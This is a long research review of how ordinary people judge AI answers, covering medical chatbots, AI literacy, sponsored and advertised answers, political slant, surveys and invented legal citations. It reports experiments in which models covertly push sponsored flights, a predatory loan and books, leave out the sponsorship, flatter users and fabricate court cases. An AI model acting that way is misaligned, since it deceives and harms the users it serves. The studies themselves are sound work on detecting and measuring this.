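The lay raters may have been fooled less than the figures suggest, because an answer counted as inaccurate if most of the doctors graded its accuracy "maybe" or worse. Some of these answers may have been harmless. The doctors also seem to have known that GPT-3 wrote the answers, which may have lowered their grades. When Shekar and colleagues compared doctors who knew the source with doctors who didn't, only those who knew rated the AI's answers below the human ones.

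In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with a chatbot's advice. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario, decide how urgently they needed care, and name the conditions they suspected. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

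| Stage | At least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

About 26 percentage points of the loss occurred before the chatbot had named a relevant condition, partly because people left out information. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, people began with only part of the necessary information, although seven of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later. At least another 34 points, more than half of the loss, occurred after the chatbot had named a relevant condition.

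Much of this later loss probably occurred because participants failed to recognise good answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of their suggestions were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. But part of the loss comes from participants listing fewer conditions than the chatbots suggested. An answer counted as correct if any condition on it was relevant, and wrong guesses weren't penalised, so someone who listed only their best guess had less chance of being marked correct.

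The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people using a chatbot. The models alone chose the correct level of urgency 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions about symptoms. Less information about symptoms would then be lost early in the conversation, but users would still have to choose among the models' suggestions.

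Medical students benefited much more from a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students didn't seem to know that answer beforehand, so it may take less knowledge to use a good answer than to find one. But students who copied a model that was usually right would also have scored well, so the gain doesn't show that they could have spotted a wrong diagnosis. The trial's cases also differed from Bean's scenarios, so the students' training may not explain the whole difference.

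*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* similarly found that correct advice helped doctors who weren't radiologists. The radiologists were already accurate on most cases, so they had little room to improve. People with some knowledge of a field may therefore gain the most when an AI is right, but also be easier to mislead than specialists when it is wrong.

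### Knowing about AI

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with help from GPT-4o. On average, people got 13.0 right and thought they had got 16.5 right. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores by more. The link was small, but it runs against the plausible idea that AI literacy makes people more careful.

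The correlation was about 0.2 in this study and a second one, so self-rated technical understanding accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. People rated their literacy after finishing the problems, and anyone inclined to think well of themselves would probably give high estimates of both their literacy and their performance. The result is therefore weak evidence that learning about AI makes people overconfident.

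In the second study, the 245 people who used AI overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems, and the 207 who worked without it overestimated theirs by 3.9. These results don't show that using AI makes people overestimate themselves. Neither group could tell very well which of their answers were right. For a typical participant, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without.

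Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, mostly measured AI literacy with tests rather than self-ratings. One test had 25 questions on topics such as where companies use algorithms and how those algorithms work. Among 234 students, each additional correct answer was associated with a drop of 0.05 points, on a five-point scale, in willingness to use AI for written assignments, so two students ten answers apart would differ by about half a point. Lower AI literacy was also associated with greater receptivity to AI in the researchers' other studies, including a comparison of 27 countries based on figures for AI skills and jobs.

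Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. People who know less about AI are more likely to be awed when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. They are keener to use it even though they think it is less capable and fear it more. But in the last study, people with higher AI literacy scores were more willing than those with lower scores to leave tasks to AI when the tasks didn't seem distinctively human. Checking two drugs for interactions may well be such a task, so an AI-literate patient might be more likely to ask a chatbot about it.

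Careless answers could produce some of the same results. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a literacy test and score near the middle of any scale, which makes them look keen on AI if most others are reluctant, and vice versa. In the student study, 42% failed an attention check, but the result held when the researchers excluded them. A bigger limitation is that all seven studies measured openness to AI, and none tested whether people could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which reluctant users may do no better than enthusiastic ones.

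### Training people to catch mistakes

Training trials give better evidence than correlations because the researchers change what people know. After the workshop in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, students used the language model differently during the science task, but their self-ratings of AI knowledge and attitudes barely changed, so a questionnaire at the end would have missed most of the workshop's effect.

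Changing how people use AI doesn't necessarily improve their judgment. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a trial with 704 people, feedback about their own thinking made participants hand less of the work to an AI assistant. But neither the feedback nor a reward for effort significantly improved their predictions of their own test scores, or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On average, participants slightly underestimated their scores, unlike the people who solved the law school problems.

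There still seems to be no good evidence on whether the benefits of training last or turn into general distrust. A trial would have to test people again weeks later, with right answers as well as wrong ones. If it used only wrong answers, training could look successful even if it made people reject many more right answers. Suppose that a course lowered a user's acceptance of wrong answers from 80% to 60%, and of right answers from 90% to 70%. With a system that was right 80% of the time, out of every 100 answers she would accept four fewer wrong ones and 16 fewer right ones.

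General distrust isn't inevitable, though. Payment and feedback led Shaw and Nave's participants to reject more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, but only on puzzles they could solve themselves.

### How much knowledge is enough

The evidence that subject knowledge helps people catch wrong AI answers is much stronger than the evidence for AI literacy, but how much it helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. If radiologists always reacted as they did in Dratsch's experiment, very experienced readers would rate 75% of mammograms correctly with an AI that was right 80% of the time, and inexperienced readers would rate 68% correctly. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the figures would be 80% and 77%. Decades of experience would then add little on average, but would help just as much on the mammograms the AI misread.

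Knowing the specific fact in question also helps more than general expertise. Most of the doctors in Gaube's experiment followed at least one wrong suggestion despite having medical degrees. To reject the chatbot's claim about Paxlovid and verapamil, the patient would need to know only that ritonavir slows the breakdown of verapamil. AI literacy can't give her that fact, but at most might prompt her to list all her medicines and call a pharmacist before she takes the tablets. Nobody has yet shown that a course would make her do either.

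## Evidence on interests and biases behind AI answers

The patient can easily find out who owns a chatbot, whether it carries advertising and what the company promises about its ads, much as Goldman's novice can look into an expert's interests. But she can't see the instructions the company adds to her question, most of the text it trained the model on, or the ratings it used to adjust the model.

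At least five things can slant an answer:

- The developer's own business. A company that earns more when people use its chatbot longer, or buy its other products, can train the model towards answers that have this effect.
- Paid placement. The company can show an advertisement beside the answer. It can also tell the model to favour certain products in the system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's question and that she normally doesn't see.
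- Political demands. An owner or a government can press the developer to train the model to avoid a subject or give one side of it, or to block some answers with separate software.
- Training data. A model that learns from published drug trials may pick up the favourable slant of those that drug companies sponsored, even if its developer has no stake in the drugs.
- Users' approval. If the people whose ratings help train a model prefer answers that agree with them, the training produces sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

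Knowing who owns a chatbot won't warn the patient about sycophancy, which can arise in a model whose developer has no advertisers at all.

### Advertising in the main chatbots

ChatGPT started showing ads in February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Less than 200 days after the launch, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The ads appear only on the Free and Go plans, as Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reports, so Plus and Pro subscribers don't see them. Since September OpenAI has also been testing agents sponsored by businesses.

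Google shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In late October it extended them to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions, according to *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026). *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom were due to follow by the end of the year. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) describes a conversation in which rows of sponsored phones and phone cases appeared after two of the answers.

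Anthropic's Claude still had no ads in November, after the company went public, but Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas* quotes advertising consultants who expect that to change.

OpenAI promises to label ads clearly, keep them away from sensitive conversations and not let them influence ChatGPT's answers, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026). A user can see whether an ad is labelled, but testing whether advertising affects the answers would require asking the same questions many times on accounts with and without ads. Suppose an advertiser's brand appeared in 30 of 100 answers on a free plan with ads and 20 of 100 on a paid plan without them. The difference of 10 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could be due to chance. Even a clear difference might exist only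 because the two plans use different models.

### Models that have a sponsor

Researchers can avoid these problems by setting up the sponsorship themselves. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt encouraged but didn't strictly require each model to prioritize certain airlines. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in every trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline can't explain the results.

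Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to users who seemed poor (49%).

Wu and colleagues also varied the commission and the user's wealth, and fitted a curve to the models' choices. In simplified form:

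log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost / user's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, β measures how much the user's finances affect its recommendations, and γ measures how much the company's earnings affect them. Most models had a fairly high α and responded to the user's finances more consistently than to the commission. They seem to have followed the suggestion to favour sponsors without calculating what the company would gain. When the user could afford only the cheap flight, they still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

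In another test, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, so a user who checked the price and departure time would have found nothing wrong. But on average, the models didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of these cases. The researchers call this concealment, although a model can omit a fact without any plan to hide it.

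This was an artificial set-up, and it doesn't show that any company runs its chatbot this way. A user may also have an easy defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models and reports that a short request from the user, about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words), removed the preference for sponsors in all of them. As the title suggests, the user asks for a table, which puts the cheap flight next to the expensive one. This defence doesn't apply to harmful sponsored products. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory loan 71% of the time, and a user who needs money quickly may not know what a better option would look like.

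### Political slant and censorship

Researchers who test AI answers for political slant first have to decide what an unslanted answer would be, and most disputes over their methods stem from this decision. Tests of sponsored answers avoid this problem because the testers know, for example, which flight is cheaper.

One way to test a model for political bias is to give it a questionnaire written for voters and place its answers on a scale from left to right. The result depends on who wrote the questionnaire, and a model that has to choose between "agree" and "disagree" may respond quite differently when a user raises the same subject in her own words. A second method is to send pairs of requests that differ only in the party they mention. If a model refused to write a critical speech about one party's leader 30 times in 100, and about the other's 10 times in 100, the gap would almost certainly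 not be due to chance. But it might have a cause other than political bias. For example, one leader might be on trial, and the model might refuse more requests that involve court cases. Testers can also ask voters from both parties to rate how slanted the answers seem, though an accurate answer will seem slanted to people who hold the false belief it corrects.

A tester can look for censorship by putting the same questions to models from several countries, in several languages, and counting refusals. Omissions are harder to detect. A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing, but may not notice when an answer leaves out a massacre they have never heard of. Comparing countries also doesn't identify the cause, because a model may have learned from text that censors had already cleaned, even if nobody ordered its developer to censor it.

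This is one of the few problems that a second chatbot can check for fairly well. Models from rival countries may share many popular misconceptions, but their governments seldom want to suppress the same events. Comparing a Chinese and an American model could help the patient far more with a question about a disputed border than with one about verapamil.

### Whether people notice hidden promotion

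In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a real catalogue. They chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used a search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Afterwards, people said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no steering. The table shows the average score.

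| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Salvi and colleagues emphasise that people chose sponsored books nearly three times as often when a chatbot tried to persuade them as when they used a search page. The increase came mainly from the instruction to persuade, since a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did not do significantly better than the search page. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but people still chose sponsored books twice as often as they would have by chance.

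Only 22.3% of people noticed steering by the chatbot that was told to persuade, and only 14.6% did when it was also told to hide this. Those who noticed could usually name the right books. The figures also imply that about 10% of people reported steering by the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. A shopper's impression that a chatbot is neutral is therefore almost no evidence that it is. If she starts out thinking it equally likely that the chatbot is promoting certain products or describing them all neutrally, noticing nothing lowers the chance that it is promoting them from 50% to 46%, or to 49% if it would try to hide it.

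The harm in this experiment was probably small. The sponsored books were no worse than the others, and people who had met a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as other participants to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. Similar persuasion could do more harm if it led a patient to take the wrong drug, since people can still enjoy a novel they were talked into buying.

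### Advice that people like to hear

AI models can be sycophantic even when no sponsor influences their answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models questions about personal problems and counted how often they approved of what the user had done. The models approved 49% more often than people did. When given posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

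The 51% is hard to interpret because the models in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint had to give one of two verdicts on these posts, and the forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong. A model choosing at random would have sided with about half of the writers without flattering anyone. The general advice questions are better evidence because the researchers could compare the models with human advisers, who approved 39% of the time. The tests ran from March to August 2025, and newer models may be less flattering.

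Even so, the forum result suggests that when a chatbot tends to agree with users, its criticism is stronger evidence than its approval. Suppose a model approves of 90% of people who are in the right and 51% of those who are in the wrong. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that she was right should raise that to only 64% if the model takes her side. If it tells her she was wrong, the chance that she was wrong rises to 83%.

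People don't seem to discount the praise. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues compared replies that approved of a person's behaviour with replies that disapproved. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Those who got the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies about 9% better and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

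In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in disputes where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They too rated the approving reply more highly, so they preferred what was, by the forum's judgment, the worse advice. In the real quarrels, nobody knew who was right, and some of the people who felt vindicated may have been right. The experiments show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but none tested a reply that weighed both sides, which people might have rated as highly as the approving one.

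This preference also gives developers a reason not to remove sycophancy, since a company that tried might lose users to one that didn't. The patient could get a sycophantic answer if she mentions that she wants to take both tablets tonight.

### The belief that machines are neutral

Users may share Lange's idea that a chatbot has fewer reasons than a person to take sides. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" and "free from bias". They mentioned objectivity about as often when the model condemned them as when it approved of them, although the researchers had fixed its verdict in advance.

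In one of the experiments, all 801 participants read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written theirs. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, yet it swayed their judgment of the dispute just as much.

The replies had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. That fits the idea that believing machines are neutral does harm, but the researchers measured this belief rather than assigning it at random. Some people may have called the adviser objective because they found its reply convincing.

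### Labels and published promises

A user can learn from a label that someone paid for a product to appear, but not whether the product suits her or what the model left out. In the e-book experiment, labels and a warning roughly doubled the detection score, while sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which could be due to chance. People may have seen the label and liked the book anyway, which would be reasonable. But since the average detection score was only 35% even with labels, many apparently didn't take the label into account at all.

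Some people don't notice ad labels. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) put labelled ads into a chatbot's replies, with a design based on Google's sponsored search results. Of 60 participants, 29 neither noticed the label nor clicked on it, 27 noticed it, and four clicked to learn more. An answer without a label may still be sponsored, since Wu and colleagues' models often failed to mention a sponsor.

Companies also publish rules for their ads and for how their models should behave, which gives outsiders something specific to test. But a model may not follow the rules its company intends it to follow. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to act only in the customer's interest, it recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often than before, in many cases over 90% of the time. A developer can likewise tell a model not to flatter people while training it on ratings that reward flattery.

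Companies can also change their position on advertising. In March 2026 Google said AI Mode had no ads for people who connected their other Google apps to it, though it expected to add them eventually. By October it was testing them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads a "last resort" in 2024, less than two years before ChatGPT began to carry them. Anthropic's pledge rules out sponsored links next to conversations with Claude, but the company still plans features to help users find and buy products, according to Digiday. Anyone who relies on a promise about ads should check its date and what it covers.

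## Browsing records, surveys and reported failures

Outside an experiment, researchers can't count the wrong answers people accept, so they rely on records of the web pages people open, survey answers, and reported mistakes.

### Clicks on search pages

In March 2025, 900 American adults let an app record their web browsing. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes what they did after searching on Google. Google sometimes puts an AI-written summary with links above the ordinary results, and it did so for 12,593 of their 68,879 searches (18%). The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other rows.

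| What people did next | Page with AI summary | Page without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to another site | about 65% | about 69% |

These figures don't prove that summaries halve clicks, because the two columns cover different kinds of search. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website and will click on it, while someone who asks when the clocks change needs only the answer. Pew also had to repeat the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some may be in the wrong column.

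The 1% comes closer to measuring how often people check, but not clicking a cited source doesn't prove that someone trusts the answer. Suppose the patient reads a summary about Paxlovid and verapamil. If she then opens the FDA's page from the ordinary results, she is counted in the 8%. If she searches again, this time for ritonavir, she is counted in the last row, and if she closes the browser and phones a pharmacist, she is counted as ending her session. In each case she has tried to verify the answer, and the phone call is probably her best attempt. People who do click a cited source may only want more detail, and those who want to check may read only a source's title, although cited pages often don't support the answer.

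An average over all searches also doesn't show which ones people check. If one search in 20 mattered, and people opened a cited source for a fifth of those and no others, the overall rate would be 1%. The rate could also be 1% if people chose at random which searches to check.

A chatbot company's logs could contain more, including follow-up questions and requests for sources. But a user who types "are you sure?" is only asking the same system again, and the logs wouldn't include the call to the pharmacist either.

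### What people tell pollsters

Surveys can ask about motives, which browsing records don't contain. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of American adults said they use AI chatbots. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) describes another Pew survey, in which 40% of Americans expected AI to make society worse and 59% distrusted the companies behind it. People who hold these opinions about the industry may still accept the next answer they read, as many of Jones and colleagues' students did after noticing that their assistant made mistakes.

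Pew Research Center surveyed 5,111 adults in October 2025, and more than a fifth said they at least sometimes used chatbots for health information. According to Healthcare Dive, only 18% of these users rated the information extremely or very accurate, but nearly half called the chatbots very convenient. Using a source they don't consider highly accurate is reasonable if people treat its answers as a starting point, but risky if they act on them.

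In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults a different question, and nearly all of those who used chatbots for health found the information helpful. About half found it really helpful (*About half of chatbot health users say the information they get from...*). The two surveys don't show that opinions improved, because helpfulness is different from accuracy. An answer can help a patient by giving her the right words to use with her doctor, but she might also call a false answer helpful if it calmed her and nothing ever contradicted it.

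In its annual survey of 48 countries and territories, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, asked people directly whether they open the sources. Across those places, 10% of people now get news from chatbots each week. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 44% of users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Users may have come to trust chatbots after good experiences, or their trust may have led them to start using chatbots. Neither explanation would show that the trust is deserved, since most users can't score the answers.

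In a Reuters Institute survey, 42% of people who get news from chatbots said they always or often click through to the original sources, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. Another published figure, 4%, is the share of all respondents who said this. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news in the countries where the institute asked this question, so 4% of all respondents is about 44% of chatbot news users, which is consistent with the 42% figure.

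Even people who click through mostly do so for reasons other than checking. The most common reason, which 51% of them gave, was wanting more detail. Chatbot users were slightly more likely than people coming from search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about its source. A third of chatbot news users said they ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is, which means they rely on the chatbot to judge sources they might have used to check it.

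### Comparing what people say with what they do

If the 42% opened a source for half of their chatbot answers and the other users never did, people would open a source for 21% of answers, compared with the 1% in Pew's browsing record. Exaggeration could explain part of this gap. Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the survey report, warns in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) that people may not remember what they did, or may give the answer that sounds better.

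But the two groups also differ. The Reuters Institute asked people who had chosen to get news from a chatbot, many of them keen followers of the news. Pew recorded Americans searching for anything, and most of them probably weren't looking for an AI summary.

Ordinary search gives a slightly fairer comparison, because both organisations have figures for it. Of people who use search engines for news, 44% told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through. On the same assumption, they would click after 22% of searches. Pew recorded clicks on 15% of pages without a summary, so people's accounts of their clicking may be roughly right in general. They could still exaggerate more about AI if they have heard that they should check it. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people whose browsing they record.

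### Invented cases in court

Reported failures, many of them from the courts, can show what happens after someone skips a check. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects legal decisions about material that AI invented, usually citations of cases that don't exist. His count had reached 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves.

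The best-known case, which Magnus also recalls, is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). A New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. They had used ChatGPT because their legal research subscription gave them little access to the federal decisions they needed. The airline's lawyers and the court both questioned the citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the two lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions. They had relied on ChatGPT for confirmation, and it had made up the copies too.

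People without a lawyer can check whether a cited case exists, even though they can't check many other legal claims. Searching court records for the case takes very little legal knowledge, and Hicks describes free tools for doing this. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes more skill, because the reader has to understand the decision.

Opposing lawyers often catch invented cases, and judges sometimes find them first, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Both are trained to check citations, and the opposing lawyer has a client who benefits, but they still miss some. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges, while preparing for the hearing, noticed at least three cases that seemed fictitious and ten more that misrepresented the law. One judge asked the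 opposing lawyer why he had not raised the errors. Courts have become less patient with such lapses. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* mentions at least two cases where judges refused fees or other relief to lawyers who had missed an opponent's fake citations. Two American judges have themselves published faulty rulings after AI errors.

*AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), by guestposter, quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited a case that did not exist. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response during an internet search of the kind Pew studied. Two High Court judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. She had the training to check the citation, so lack of knowledge can't explain why she didn't.

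Consultants have made similar mistakes. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026) covers a report by the consulting firm KPMG. It also covers a warning from GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, about invented citations. As in court, an outsider can expose an invented citation without knowing much about the subject, but would find it harder to recognise bad advice in the same report.

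### Why a list of failures gives no error rate

The number of new court cases seems to be falling. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would have about 200. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better AI models and tools.

Some of this fall may disappear as he finds more decisions from recent quarters. The quarterly figures imply that courts had issued roughly 1,630 of the decisions now on his list by 17 May, assuming an even pace within the second quarter, but the list contained only 1,455 on that date. He therefore seems to have added about 175 of them after that date.

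*Legal Hallucination* also gives a reason to doubt that better models are the only explanation. It tested eight ChatGPT models released from late 2023 to late 2025 and found no consistent decline in invented legal citations. This doesn't rule out an improvement in 2026, when newer models became available. But lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or courts may be less likely to mention an invented case in a decision.

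Even a complete list of decisions would not give the rate at which AI makes mistakes. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* compares the known American cases with all court cases filed there since the start of 2023, and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. It acknowledges that this leaves out errors nobody caught and includes cases in which nobody used AI. The relation is roughly:

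documented share of all cases = share using AI × share of those with an invented citation × share of those inventions that reach the record

The list shows how many cases with invented citations were recorded, but not how often people used AI or what share of the inventions reached the record. If people used AI in 5% of cases and a tenth of the inventions were recorded, about one AI-assisted case in 200 would contain an invented citation. If they used it in half of all cases and half of the inventions were recorded, the rate would be about one in 10,000. Both estimates fit the same list, and neither is the chance that a single AI answer is wrong.

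Readers also can't easily tell from such lists who makes mistakes most often. In Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), people representing themselves account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%. Lee, a barrister, warns that these figures don't establish comparative error rates. To calculate those, he would need to know how many people in each group used AI and how thoroughly courts checked their citations. His list also includes suspected and disputed cases, so some of the false citations may not have come from AI. Lawyers made citation errors before chatbots existed, and the checking program in *Legal Hallucination* found several in old briefs to state supreme courts.

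These lists leave out correct answers, because judges don't write decisions just to record that every citation was real. The lists also favour errors that are easy to prove. The best program in *Legal Hallucination* reliably caught non-existent cases but was less reliable at detecting misquotations and real cases that didn't support the argument. If AI tools stopped inventing cases but kept misdescribing real ones, the number of reported failures could fall much faster than the number of errors.

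Courts are also unusually good at exposing mistakes, because opponents have a motive to look for them, judges can demand an explanation, and records are public. The patient at home has none of these safeguards. If she follows bad advice about verapamil, has a dizzy spell and recovers, her case probably won't appear on any list.

### Why laboratory and field results differ

People check AI answers much more often in experiments than in Pew's browsing records. Click counts from Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta imply that people opened a source for 21% to 33% of the answers that had links, compared with 1% of the Google pages with a summary in Pew's data. People in an experiment know they are being watched and have been asked to get the answers right. The researchers also chose difficult questions, whereas many Google searches are about things that hardly need checking.

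Errors were also far more common in the experiment. A person who checks 20 answers from a system that is wrong half the time will find about ten errors, if her checks are good enough. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, she will find about one. Ordinary users may therefore learn that checking is seldom worthwhile. That is sensible on average, but it leaves them exposed to the occasional wrong answer that could hurt them.

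Lack of time is a weaker explanation than it seems for why people don't check AI summaries. About 58% of Pew's participants saw at least one summary that month, and those who did averaged roughly 24 searches with a summary. Opening a source took Theta's users about a minute, so checking every summary would have taken about 24 minutes a month, although even a minute is too long to spend on a question that doesn't matter.

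Higher stakes should make people check more than they do in experiments that pay a few cents per answer, but the court cases show that some people don't check even when the stakes are high. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* risked their client's case and their own reputations, and looking up six decisions would have taken far less time than defending them. People who see no chance of an error have no reason to check, and one of the two lawyers later explained that he had not known ChatGPT could make up cases.

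## Auditors, testers and regulators who vouch for AI

An intermediary is a body that tests or certifies AI systems for people who can't do so themselves. If a good one had tested the patient's chatbot on drug interactions, she would not need to know which claims to check. Testing also takes much less work overall when one body does it for everyone. Few users will make the 300 or so error-free checks needed to show an error rate below 1%, but a tester can make them once and publish the result for millions of people. Users then have to judge only the intermediary, though they may need someone else to vouch for it.

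An intermediary needs five things:

- access to the system that people actually use
- the competence to tell right answers from wrong ones
- independence from the company that sells the system
- a penalty for error, so that it loses something if it passes a bad product
- a signal, such as a score or a seal, that lay people understand

Suppose half of all medical chatbots are good enough for a patient, and a certifier passes 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The certifier's seal then raises the chance that the patient's chatbot is good from 50% to 83%. If the certifier depends on developers' fees and passes 60% of the bad ones, the seal raises the chance only to 61%, though it looks the same to the patient.

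*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) applies an idea from economics, the "market for lemons", to AI. Buyers of used cars who can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") won't pay extra for quality, so owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, a developer who spends heavily on accuracy may not be rewarded for it if users have no trustworthy signal that the product is better.

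### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

In 2023 and 2024, companies that sell legal research tools told lawyers they had largely solved the problem of invented cases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said its system avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Both companies' tools retrieve legal documents before writing an answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues found in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) that the companies had offered no evidence for these claims, and they tested three of the tools.

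The researchers prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Some asked for simple facts, others concerned law that had changed or that differed between courts, and 22 contained a false premise. Graders with legal knowledge marked each answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the answer, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims.

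| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database. Ask Practical Law AI seems as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, it hallucinated in nearly half of its answers, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

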